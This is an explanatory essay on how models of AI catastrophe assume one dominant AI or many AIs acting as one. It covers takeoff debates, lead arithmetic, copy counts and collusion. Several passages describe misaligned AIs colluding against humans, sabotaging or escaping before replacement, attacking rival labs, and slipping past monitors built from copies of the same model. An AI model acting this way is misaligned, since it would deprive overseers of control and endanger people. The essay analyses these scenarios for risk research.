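# Assumptions about AI power and unity in catastrophic-risk scenarios

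## One dominant AI, or many acting as one: the assumptions and terms

Research on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) studies how AI systems might cause mass death or take control of the future from humans. This work has to make assumptions about how many AI systems there are, how powerful they are and whether they cooperate. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein allows the AI side to be a single superintelligent agent, far more capable than any human. It could also be a swarm of identical, weaker agents acting together, or a union, corporation or government of different AIs acting under some agreement. Goldstein applies the same bargaining model to all of these cases, arguing that the structure of the game matters more than the structure of the players.

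Two simplifications reduce that range to a single opponent for humanity. "One dominant system" assumes that a single AI becomes more powerful than all rivals and all humans combined. "Many systems acting as one" assumes that separate AI systems cooperate so closely that they can be modeled as one agent. Under the first assumption the other AIs are too weak to matter, while under the second they remain strong but act as allies. Evidence against one assumption may therefore not count against the other. For example, if the leading developers stayed level with each other for decades, dominance would look less likely, but their systems could still collude.

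The swarm is possible because anyone who holds an AI model's weights can run many copies of it at once. The weights are a very large set of numbers that a developer adjusts during training, and they determine how the model behaves. Each running copy is called an instance. In *Paths to singleton*, an attempt to map the ways AI could concentrate power, Hoffman assumes without argument that agents with the same utility function coordinate well enough for an analyst to treat them as one. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent tries to make that number as high as possible. Instances with the same weights do not necessarily have the same utility function. For example, two instances of one model that each try to maximise their own user's profits have opposed goals if the users are competitors.

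Goldstein writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means an AI system that can do most of the cognitive work humans can do. He starts with a similar idea, a system that can substitute for human labour across a wide range of the economy, but his AGIs also have goals that conflict with humanity's, reason strategically and hold a roughly human degree of power. They are therefore misaligned, meaning that their goals or behaviour conflict with what developers or users intend. The worst outcome usually discussed is takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. A takeover could in principle kill nobody, so an estimate of how likely it is is not enough to judge how bad it would be. A failed AI revolt could also kill millions without a takeover.

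### Idealisation

An idealisation is a simplification in a model that the modeller knows to be false, or cannot show to be true, but keeps because it makes the model usable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* lists the frictionless plane among the standard examples. To work out how a block slides down a slope, a physicist first assumes there is no friction, then adds it and corrects the answer. Some philosophers use "Galilean" only for idealisations that a modeller can remove step by step in this way. Others have pointed out distortions that a modeller cannot remove without dismantling the model.

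The harm a simplification does also depends on the question. On a steep slope of ice, ignoring friction changes the block's calculated speed a little. On a gentle wooden slope, it gives the wrong kind of answer, because the imaginary block slides while a real one would stay still.

Economics has a well-known case in which a simplifying assumption produced a model's result. In *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), Solow called an assumption "crucial" if the conclusions are sensitive to it, and argued that crucial assumptions should be reasonably realistic. He was criticizing the growth model of Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, in which each unit of output takes *a* units of capital and *b* units of labour, and no firm can use more of one to save on the other. Output is therefore the smaller of *K/a* and *L/b*, where *K* is the stock of capital and *L* the labour force. If people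 save a share *s* of output, fully employed capital grows at the rate *s/a*, while the labour force grows at its own rate *n*. The economy stays in balance only if the two rates happen to be equal. Otherwise, unemployment grows when *s/a* is lower than *n*, and more and more capital stands idle when it is higher.

Solow kept the other assumptions but let firms substitute labour for capital. Capital per worker, *r*, then changes at the rate *s·f(r) − n·r*, where *f(r)* is output per worker. In the ordinary case, with diminishing returns to capital, *r* moves towards the level at which the two terms are equal, wherever it started. The economy no longer balances on a knife-edge, because that instability came from the fixed proportions.

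Models of AI catastrophe can have the same weakness. A modeller who defines the AI side as one agent stronger than all of humanity, and then derives that humanity would lose a war, has assumed the conclusion. The effect of this simplification is harder to predict if the modeller uses the same single agent to ask whether the two sides could find a deal that both prefer to fighting.

A conclusion about perfectly united AIs may also not hold for nearly united ones. According to the philosopher Laymon, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scientists may apply a result from the ideal case to real systems only if those systems behave more and more like the ideal as their conditions approach it. Some physical systems don't meet this condition, because they behave differently at the limit from how they behave just short of it. A secret plot might not meet it either. If 999 out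 of 1,000 instances keep to the plan and the last one reports it to the developer, the AIs are almost perfectly united, but the plot may still fail completely.

### States as single minds

A unitary actor is a group that a model treats as having one set of goals and making one decision. Students of war have long treated countries this way. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1968) explained that a state treated as a unitary actor has one set of goals, sees one set of options and makes one estimate of what would follow from each option. Most analysts who asked why the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba reasoned this way, looking for a Soviet goal that would have made the missiles a sensible choice. Allison thought the shorthand productive because it turns the activity of many officials into something an analyst can handle.

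He also made the now-standard complaint that the maker of government policy is really "a conglomerate of large organizations and political actors". He suggested imagining someone who watches chess on a screen that shows only the moves. The viewer would naturally guess that one player is trying to win. After several games, the moves might fit better with a loose alliance of organisations, each moving its own pieces by routine, or with several players who want different things and bargain over each move. Such players might move a black rook in a way that helps to lose a black knight, with no comparable gain for black, because the move leaves the rook as the chief guardian of its side of the board.

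Goldstein's bargaining model comes from Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). Fearon acknowledged in a footnote that "rational unitary-actor explanations" might be a more accurate label for his subject. He left out leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while the population bears its costs, though he believed such cases were very important in practice. According to Game Theory 101's *Bargaining and Leaders*, adding leaders to the model can widen the range of deals that both sides would accept, or eliminate it if a leader gains enough from fighting.

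Goldstein follows Fearon in leaving out competition between special interests within a state. He argues that nobody can say much now about the motives of particular leaders or interest groups in a future conflict. That is a fair reason for the omission, but those motives could still matter.

### Words for concentrated power

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to take control of the world against all opposition. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, takes the idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and proposes a more specific test, which requires the leader to have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. A system that would probably win a war but has no effective countermeasure if an enemy cuts the power to its data centres fails this test.

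A singleton is a single agent or body that makes the highest-level decisions for the whole world. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says it can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton may arise because someone used a decisive strategic advantage, but it could also be a democratic world republic that nations founded by agreement.

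Bostrom also allows a singleton to contain a great variety of independent agents with separate goals, as a liberal democracy does. He suggests that one could form if all advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values. The term therefore covers both a single dominant AI and a population of AIs whose shared values or rules let them govern the world together.

An outcome is unipolar if one agent holds the decisive power and multipolar if several do. Hoffman describes the present human world as multipolar and potentially unstable. Takahashi distinguishes two futures with many powerful AIs. In the one he calls multipolar, a singleton (a single dominant agent) remains technically possible, but treaties or other outside forces stop any agent from getting far enough ahead. In the "ecosystem", AI systems reach the limits of their improvement before any can dominate. Humans come to depend on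 a network of interdependent agents that nobody can shut down, like the internet or the power grid, and whose overall behaviour may become unpredictable.

### Six assumptions

A model with one AI opponent usually needs assumptions beyond unity or dominance to reach a catastrophe. Such accounts rely on varying combinations of six assumptions.

1. **The AI side is united.** Goldstein himself treats unity as something that humans could influence. He suggests building AIs on a wide range of architectures, so that they find it harder to coordinate, and recalls Thomas Schelling's mob of twenty that cannot overpower one man with six bullets unless its members act together. If real AIs would stay divided, assuming unity overstates the likelihood of takeover, but it may understate the likelihood of fighting. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), an experiment in which language models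 chose in each period between attacking and doing nothing, a multipolar set-up raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points over the baseline. One attack ended the game, so part of the rise may come simply from having more players who could attack.

2. **The human side is united, or simply outmatched.** *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) has just two players, "the AGI and the human authorities". The AGI can stay peaceful or seize control, and the authorities can trust it or strike first. No government in this game hesitates while another strikes, and no human faction takes the AGI's side. Human division could raise the likelihood of takeover by delaying a response or giving the AI human allies, yet scattered and independent groups might be harder to destroy in one blow, which would lower the severity.

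3. **The AI's level of power is a given.** Goldstein chooses a roughly human level because much weaker systems would pose little risk, while models of strategic conflict lose their interest when one side is vastly stronger, as when humans step on ant-hills. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, likewise study AIs that are "moderately powerful". Goldstein does go on to examine rapid growth in AI power as a cause of war, so what he fixes is the starting point. A low level makes catastrophe look unlikely or limited and a very high one makes human defeat look almost certain, so the choice can settle much of both estimates before the analysis begins.

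4. **The AI pursues stable goals coherently.** Hoffman assumes that advanced AIs will behave as though they had utility functions, and does not separate a powerful AI that ruins the world by mistake from one that wanted the result. Goldstein assumes that both sides act by and large rationally, and calls this a worst case, in the sense that war may come even if everyone plays well. An AI with unstable goals might abandon a long plan for takeover, which lowers the likelihood of that outcome, but it might also blunder into a destructive conflict that a more coherent system would avoid.

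5. **No rival AI can resist.** Takahashi doubts that a small lead would be enough. For many problems the computation needed grows steeply with the number of variables, so each extra unit of computing power buys less and less foresight, and a leader would need overwhelming superiority to be sure of repelling attacks. He also allows for luck: a leader with a temporary edge might turn it into a decisive one before the others catch up. Capable rivals lower the likelihood that one system takes over if they are willing to resist it, although a war between AIs could itself do great damage to people and so raise the severity.

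6. **Plans meet little physical or practical delay.** An AI that wants better hardware has to test new designs, and Takahashi points out that physical experiments take the time they take, while detailed simulations can be slower still. Distance matters too. Signals cannot outrun light, and results in computer science limit how quickly and reliably scattered machines can reach agreement when some of them may fail, although patient systems can often work around those limits. Long delays lower the likelihood of takeover if humans notice the plan and use the time to stop it, and they can reduce the severity if people limit the damage before the plan is complete.

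## The argument that one AI system will pull ahead of all others

The case for one dominant system rests mostly on the idea that AI could speed up AI research. A developer with a small lead would benefit first, and its lead might grow until the developer or its AI could take control of the world.

1. **AI improves AI research.** AI systems do a growing share of the work of designing, training and testing their successors.
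2. **The improvement compounds.** Each better system makes the next improvement larger or quicker, and this continues long enough to matter.
3. **The leader's gain outruns its rivals'.** Improvements stay mostly inside the project that made them, because competitors cannot copy them fast enough.
4. **The lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage.** Better AI turns into enough military, economic or political power to overcome all opposition.
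5. **The AI uses it.** The leading system takes control when it could have traded, bargained or waited.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If each has an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the conclusion has about a 33% chance. The AI must also be misaligned to take power for itself. Otherwise, whoever controls the AI would rule.

### From Good to Bostrom

The argument begins with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), in which the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. His argument concerns how far machines would surpass people, and it would apply equally well if twenty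 laboratories reached that point in the same week.

The number of machines that would take part became the main issue in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the subject for months on their shared blog. Hanson's *AI Go Foom* (2008) summarised the position he opposed, that a single computer might go within days from less than human intelligence to enough intelligence to take over the world. Such a rise became known as "foom".

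Yudkowsky's argument that one AI will pull ahead starts from two equations. If constant effort produces constant progress, then *y = m·t*, a straight line. If the rate of progress is proportional to what the process has already achieved, then *dy/dt = m·y*, and *y* grows exponentially. Computers had improved exponentially while the brains of the people designing them stayed the same. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky argued that once the improving computers did the research themselves, progress should either fizzle out or become much faster than exponential. Anything in between would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely. He compared the AI to a pile of uranium, where adding more uranium can turn a reaction that dies away into one that grows. A slowly improving AI might cross a similar threshold by seizing poorly defended computers on the internet.

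Hanson found the mathematics unpersuasive. In a real economy, dozens of factors speed one another up, and the result has usually been steady exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. A model can produce infinite growth if it includes only two factors that reinforce each other and leaves out diminishing returns. Hanson thought another jump was possible within a century, to growth a hundred or a thousand times faster than today's, but he expected it to speed up growth across a whole economy of AI developers together.

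By the end he had decided that the "real sticking point" was locality, meaning whether gains stay with the project that makes them. Yudkowsky thought they would, because AI programs of different designs could not exchange what they had learned. Even two copies of one program that had separately formed a concept of an apple, he argued, would need a common language before they could trade thoughts about it. Hanson distinguished an AI's architecture, its deepest design features, from its content, the many small pieces of knowledge and skill that developers can sell or share. He argued that no project could get far ahead if progress came mainly from content. If it came from architecture, he calculated, twenty deep insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, which he thought "nowhere near enough" for one project to overtake the world.

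Later developments partly supported each of them. Yudkowsky had expected that an AI able to do biology research would need many other abilities, and today's general-purpose language models fit that better than an economy of narrow specialists would. But his evidence for locality is weaker now. In 2008 he could point out that nobody bought ready-made learned content and plugged it into a new AI. Developers now download each other's published weights and train them further, or train a model on the outputs of a competitor's model, which is called distillation.

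Hanson and Yudkowsky met again in 2011 for a debate at a trading firm. The motion, which Hanson recorded in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers of the farming and industrial revolutions did. Yudkowsky argued in favour, and led by 45 votes to 40 before the debate but trailed by 32 to 33 afterwards. Twenty fewer people voted the second time, so the result is weak evidence of which arguments were better. Yudkowsky's later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* still listed whether an explosion would be local or distributed as a separate topic, and described the economics of the whole process as an open problem.

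In Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), whether one AI system pulls ahead depends on how long the intelligence explosion lasts compared with the gap between competitors. He treated the speed of improvement as optimisation power (the amount of skilled effort going into the system) divided by recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving it further). *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace's discussion of the relevant chapter, describes a crossover point after which much of the effort comes from the AI itself.

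A simple case shows why recalcitrance matters. Let *I* stand for the AI's intelligence, and suppose that after the crossover the optimisation power is proportional to *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, *I* grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*, *I* grows linearly. If recalcitrance is proportional to 1/*I*, the growth rate is proportional to *I²*, and the equation gives infinite intelligence at a finite date. A real system would reach some physical limit first, but it could grow very quickly before then. Bostrom expected recalcitrance to fall and judged a fast or medium takeoff likely, while allowing for a slow one. Grace wrote that she did not think the argument held.

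Bostrom argued that if the leader's takeoff lasts a few days, a competitor three months behind will not have started its own before the first is over, but if it lasts decades, many projects will go through it at the same time. He also gave a reason to expect the winner to use its advantage. Human leaders with a large lead have often held back, as the United States did during the four years when it alone had the atomic bomb. They did so because officials disagreed, the public had its own views, and nobody could be sure of the outcome. A single AI with one set of goals might have fewer such reasons for restraint, and so might form a singleton. The severity of the outcome would then depend almost entirely on that system's goals, since nothing else would be strong enough to correct it.

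### When a six-month lead widens

Suppose two developers follow the same path, one six months behind the other, and capability doubles every six months. The leader is always twice as capable as the follower, but the absolute difference between them grows. The difference is 1 when the leader is at level 2 and the follower is at level 1, and it is 32 when the leader reaches level 64 and the follower is at level 32.

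Each doubling could instead take less time than the one before: six months for the first, then five, four, three, two and one. The follower would go through the same sequence, still six months late.

| Month | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Leader's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 11 | 4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 15 | 8 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 18 | 16 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 32 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
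| 21 | 64 | 8 | 8.0 |

The follower stays six months behind without slowing down or making any mistakes, but by month 21 the leader has gone through three doublings in the latest six months.

When the doubling time is steady, the leader's multiple equals 2 raised to the power of the time lag divided by the doubling time. With a lag of six months, a doubling time of a year gives a multiple of 1.4, three months gives 4 and one month gives 64. If the lag stays constant, the multiple therefore grows as the doubling time shortens and shrinks as it lengthens. The premise that improvements compound has to mean that the growth rate itself keeps rising, at least for a while, because steady exponential growth would leave the multiple unchanged.

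How much the multiple matters depends on the contest. In a war of attrition, relative strength matters most. But if a single ability is decisive, such as finding and disabling all of an enemy's nuclear missiles at once, the first AI to have it might win with a multiple of only 1.4, provided that it acts before the follower catches up or finds a defence.

The example also assumes that the follower's lag never changes. Spies, departing employees and published papers all tend to shorten it. If the doubling time and the lag both fell to one month, the leader would again be only twice as capable. Kokotajlo (2019), who later worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that even a gradual takeoff, with many projects growing at once, could produce a winner. If AI speeds up technology tenfold, a lead of 3 years might be enough, and if it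 speeds it up a hundredfold, 0.3 years might be, because either lead would be worth about thirty years of progress at the old pace. A leader could protect its position by hoarding its discoveries. Kokotajlo conceded that the argument fails if the same acceleration makes secrets leak ten times as fast.

### Diminishing returns, hardware and coalitions

The evidence so far suggests that intelligence gets harder to increase. Under the scaling laws that describe how language models improve with size, each further fixed reduction in a model's error requires multiplying the computing power. Research effort has also grown quickly, so progress may have stayed steady only because much more work now goes into each step. If each step keeps requiring more work after AI takes over the research, the doubling time might not shrink at all.

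There are ways around this. Better algorithms might raise efficiency for a time without more data or chips, and the improved system could then look for even better ones. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, held for decades, although sustaining it took growing research spending. An AI might also learn new skills while it works, as people do, or rewrite the ordinary software around its neural network in an afternoon.

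Retraining the network takes longer than making small changes to it. If training a successor takes three to six months, a developer with a six-month lead completes one or two rounds of improvement before its rival begins. Small, fast changes between rounds could add to this, but a runaway lead requires the AI's capability to double in much less time than the gap between competitors. A large language model produces at most a few thousand words or word fragments per second in a single stream, because each one takes an enormous number of operations. Early writers on the intelligence explosion sometimes imagined an AI thinking at the speed of a computer's basic operations, which is billions per second.

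More computing power would help, but making chips, building data centres and connecting them to electricity takes months or years. The need for hardware also affects who benefits. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops: one in software alone, one that also improves chip technology, and one that runs through the whole industrial base. Software improvements could stay inside one company. A loop that included chip technology would probably also give power to Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which host important parts of the semiconductor supply chain. A loop that involved all of industry might favour China and the Gulf states. People who agree about how fast AI will improve could therefore disagree about whether one system will dominate.

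Even if no AI wins quickly, a head start might compound for years, as when the largest empire in a strategy game uses its land to raise more soldiers and its soldiers to take more land. Human players stop this by allying against the leader. If one AI had 30% of the total power and four others had 17.5% each, the leader could beat any one of them, but any two together would have 35%. Such coalitions could keep several powers in place indefinitely.

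Whether weaker AIs could join together to stop a leading one depends on whether they notice the danger in time and trust one another enough to act. The leader might bribe one of them or hide its strength. Large AI organisations might also escape some of the problems that hold back large human ones, because their parts could exchange information much faster than people can talk, and perhaps with fewer conflicts of interest. But safety measures could help keep several powers in place, because defences strong enough to stop a misaligned AI from seizing power could also stop a well-behaved AI from disabling its misaligned rivals.

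A simpler objection from history is that wealth among individuals, power among countries and revenue among companies are all very unequal, yet one holder rarely has as much as 80% of the total. If AIs resemble people, countries or companies in this respect, a single winner should be unusual. This conclusion depends heavily on the choice of comparison. A commenter on *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky* observed that the first animals with human-level intelligence came to dominate all the others, but the first farmers did not come to dominate all other humans. Neighbours could learn farming by watching, and an AI's methods might or might not spread in the same way.

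### From intelligence to power

A very capable AI would still need a way to turn its lead into control. The quickest might be a cyberattack on competing laboratories, which could delete their models or introduce faults that their engineers would struggle to find. Gaining political influence or buying up the world's computing power would probably take too long if the lead lasted only a few months.

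In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether a slight lead would be enough to dominate rivals. They use a stricter definition of AGI than usual, which requires a system to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. People who want their country to win the race often seem to picture some level of AI capability that gives its owner complete superiority over anyone one level below. Perhaps no single step does this. If levels were numbered as they arrived, an actor at level 30 might dominate only rivals who were still at level 15. That would require a long lead, and competitors have several ways to shorten one.

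A state that stole the weights of the leading model could close most of the gap at once, if it had the computers and expertise to run and improve the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a framework with five levels of security, of which only the highest would withstand the most determined operations by well-resourced states. They put AI companies at about level two or three. A state that could not steal the weights might instead sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

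Such attacks would make dominance harder to achieve, but they could themselves cause a catastrophe. A government that expects its rival to gain total superiority next year has a reason to start a war now. The belief that one AI will pull ahead could therefore make a great war more likely, even if none ever does.

Greater intelligence also does not translate directly into military strength. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on Ding and Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn an AI lead into military dominance. Armies need large numbers of weapons, and even an excellent drone design is of little use until factories have built the drones. Anyone trying to rule the world would also have to deal with their opponents' nuclear missiles. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*,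 Leopold Aschenbrenner argues instead that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage.

The war in Afghanistan is a common example of superior technology failing to bring victory. The United States was vastly richer and better armed than the Taliban, but it withdrew in 2021 and the Taliban returned to power. But the United States was fighting a limited war, and its voters and officials wanted to spend the money on other things. An AI trying to take over the world would have no voters and might not limit its means. The Spanish conquest of Mexico is closer to what the pessimists fear, since Cortés landed with only a few hundred soldiers. He still needed many thousands of Indigenous allies, though, and smallpox weakened his enemies. An AI with a modest technical lead might also need allies, and it could look for them among humans.

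An AI that could win a war against humans might still do better by trading with them. War destroys resources and carries some risk of defeat, while an AI that obeyed the law could become very rich in an economy that still had courts and property. If humans were weak, the AI could defeat them more easily, but it would also have little to fear from leaving them alone.

An AI choosing between trade and war might expect to end up with 40% of the world's resources if it trades. If it fights, it might have a 90% chance of winning everything, but the war would destroy a fifth of the resources. Fighting would give it 72% on average, so an AI that always wants more should attack. An AI that can do everything it cares about with 40% would risk a one-in-ten chance of losing everything for no benefit. The argument from trade is therefore strongest for AIs with modest goals or a strong dislike of risk,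 and nobody has shown that advanced AIs will have either. Laws might not restrain AIs without these traits forever. Sulla in Rome and Napoleon in France both overthrew the rules of their republics once they had enough force.

### Measured leads in late 2026

Researchers can now test parts of the argument. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the firm Artificial Analysis to compare open models, whose weights anyone can download, with the best closed models available to the public. On December 3, the strongest open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the strongest American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

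The gap can be wider for a particular skill. The research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Differences in method may partly explain why this is longer than Raschka's three months. If the gap in cybersecurity really is wider, it matters more than an average score would suggest, because a cyberattack is one of the few ways to turn a short lead into lasting superiority.

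The gap between the leading closed developers may be even smaller. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on November 23, 2026. This algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. The nearly simultaneous releases make it less likely that either company was far ahead in mathematics. But one company could have finished weeks earlier and published only when it heard that the other was about to.

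The evidence above counts against the premise that the leader's gains outrun everyone else's, at least for systems people can see. The evidence on whether AI improves AI research supports it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluator METR (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR, which had access to internal data, thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

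Doubling the pace of progress would square the leader's multiple over a rival that stayed three months behind. If capability used to double every six months, the multiple would rise from 1.4 to 2. That increase is noticeable but far short of dominance, and one acceleration does not show that more will follow. METR's estimate also covers only one company. If OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers have had similar help from their own AIs, they may have sped up enough to keep the multiple where it was. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers accelerate.

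Public comparisons are much less informative about unreleased models, and the leading laboratories have stronger systems than the ones they sell. If a company finishes a model in January and releases it in October, and a competitor finishes and immediately releases an equally good one the following January, the public gap is three months but the real gap is a year. The real gap could grow while the public gap stayed at three months if the company held back each new model for longer than the last.

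A developer whose AI had begun to improve itself rapidly would have good reasons to keep it private. It could use the system for its own research, prevent competitors from distilling it and avoid alarming governments. The fact that open models are only three to seven months behind the public frontier is therefore good evidence that dangerous abilities spread quickly once a company sells models that have them, but only weak evidence that no company is pulling ahead in private. A better test would compare rival companies' best internal models on the same date, and repeat the comparison often enough to see whether the gap was growing.

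## The argument that many AI systems will act as one

Several AIs of similar strength could still confront humanity as one opponent if they worked together. Instances of one model might share goals because they share weights. AIs with different goals might form an alliance, merge, found a government or become parts of a larger system.

### How many copies

Training an AI takes far more computing than running it, so the computers that trained a model can then run a great many copies of it. Suppose that training the first AI able to do a human's intellectual work takes 10³⁰ operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run about 300 million copies for a year each, a number equal to about 6% of the world's 5 billion working-age people.

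These inputs are guesses about an AI built around 2036, and either could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, estimates that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, given the computing clusters he expects by about 2027. Each instance would take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Two million instances at ten times human speed could do the work of 20 million people, as long as they didn't have to wait for slower software or the physical world.

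A limited budget could restrict the number of copies at first. If a developer rented its computers and spent 99% of its budget on training, the remaining 1% would pay to run only about 3 million of the 300 million copies. But investors would probably offer more money once the model worked.

This arithmetic gives the size of a workforce. The copies would be a united force only if they also wanted the same outcome, knew this about one another and could carry out a plan before humans stopped them. Similarly, a country of 300 million people does not have an army of 300 million, and most of its workers compete with one another.

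### Copies with the same weights

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that collusion may arise naturally between instances of one superintelligent AI, or between an AI and improved versions of itself, if they are built to have the same goals. Copying a model's weights also copies any goals that training has built into them, far more exactly than parents pass values to children. If a developer retrains the model and sends the update to a million instances, any new goal would reach all of them. An instance can also guess what another will do by working out what it would do itself.

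The argument that copies of a model will act together works better for some goals than for others. If a model wants there to be as many paperclips as possible, all its copies want the same thing, and each might accept deletion to help the plan. If it wants a high score on its own task, each copy wants that score for itself and may have no reason to help the others. Copies can also receive conflicting instructions, as when a security company tells one to attack a network and another to defend it. These two are real opponents if the instructions set their goals, but they could secretly cooperate if the instructions only direct their behaviour and a deeper goal remains in the weights. Researchers cannot yet read a model's goals from its weights reliably enough to tell which is true.

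Companies also replace their models. If version 1 has the goal of making blue paperclips and the developer trains version 2 to make red ones, version 2's success does nothing for version 1's goal, so version 1 may try to sabotage its successor or escape before the release. It might act long before it was strong enough to win. That would make takeover less likely but failed attempts more common, and some of those could be deadly.

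Even small differences in training might matter. People have nearly identical genes and often similar upbringings, but they disagree about religion and politics. Instances of one model have fewer ways to diverge, since they share the same training and differ only in their tasks and memories. A difference in values also has to be large to prevent an alliance. An AI that rated version 2's ideal future at 70% of its own ideal, and continued human rule at 10%, would still want to help version 2 against humans.

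If companies build most of their agents on a handful of models, the agents may turn out safe or unsafe together. A failure would then be more severe, because few well-behaved AIs would be left to resist. But testers who found a flaw in one instance would know to look for it in all the others.

### Allies with different goals

AIs with different goals might still join forces if humans stood in the way of all of them. Bengio and colleagues argue that it is rational for two AIs to work together in ways that harm humans if this makes their goals easier to achieve, even if nobody programmed them to cooperate. They add that superintelligent AIs may cooperate more easily than people do, because they could communicate quickly, inspect one another's internal workings or use a better theory of decision-making. This might let them escape the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying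 the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they betray each other than if they cooperate.

AIs that would all benefit from a revolt can still each have a reason to stay out of it. For example, 1,000 AIs might each gain 100 units from a successful revolt, whether or not they joined. Each AI that joins raises the chance of success by 0.05 percentage points but takes on an expected loss of 1 unit, because humans may catch and delete it. Joining raises its own expected gain by only 0.05 units, so a selfish AI stays out, even though each AI would gain an expected 50 units if all 1,000 joined. AIs that cared about the total gain would join, since each adds an expected 50 units to it. Selfish AIs would need some way to reward those that join or punish those that don't.

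*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that superintelligent AIs could solve this problem without talking. It claims that some methods of reasoning are better than others, so all such AIs would arrive at them independently. Each could then predict the others from its own conclusions, see that all of them would gain from a conspiracy, and act as though they had agreed to one. But two chess programs running the same algorithm can predict each other well and still play to win. Prediction is also harder when the AIs have different information, for example if humans have secretly offered one of them a reward.

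Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, considers collusion fragile. He lists conditions that help it and opposite conditions that disrupt it.

| Condition | Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AIs | Small | Large |
| Effect of a defector | The plot survives | The plot fails |
| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals |
| Decisions | Repeated, and visible to all | Made once, and mostly hidden |
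| Knowledge | All know the situation, and know that the others know it | Many important facts are not common knowledge |

Drexler's design was for AIs that answer questions, with some proposing answers and others criticising them. Any one critic could expose a deception. Each AI would receive only the information it needed and keep no memory of earlier tasks. Many current AI agents remember past work, message one another and use the internet, so the conditions that help collusion are more common among them than in his design.

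Having many AIs protects humans only if the AIs decide independently. If each member of a plot has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 90% with 10 members, 37% with 100 and about 0.004% with 1,000. A thousand instances of one model in the same situation might all decide alike, and then the plot could stay secret 99% of the time. A company that uses a model to watch other copies of itself may therefore gain much less safety than it would from the same number of independent monitors.

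Humans could pay AIs to inform on plots. An AI that expects a one-in-five chance of gaining a tenth of the world's resources from a plot should prefer a guaranteed 3%, unless it favors risk. But it would have to trust humans to keep paying after the danger had passed, and the other plotters could promise it more. Dictators who reward informers defeat many plots, though a later plot sometimes overthrows them.

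A shared position doesn't always produce a conspiracy, either. Prosecutors and defence lawyers share training and jargon and meet every week, and the defendant is a stranger to them, yet they mostly oppose each other as their jobs require. However, they work under courts and professional rules, which powerful AIs might be able to ignore.

Humans could also lose to AIs that never unite. The European empires fought one another repeatedly and recruited local allies, but few peoples kept their independence by playing one empire against another. Siam, which lay between British and French colonies, was an exception. Rivalry between AIs may give humans more time and more chances to make deals, but still not leave humans in control at the end.

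### Merging into one agent

Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge, and Dai (2008) pointed out in *trade or merge?* that AIs would have the same choice. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss good deals because neither knows everything the other knows. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the managers of a larger firm may look after themselves instead of the owners. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive for AIs, which could create a third AI to pursue their joint aims. Unlike a firm's managers, that AI need not have interests of its own that conflict with those aims.

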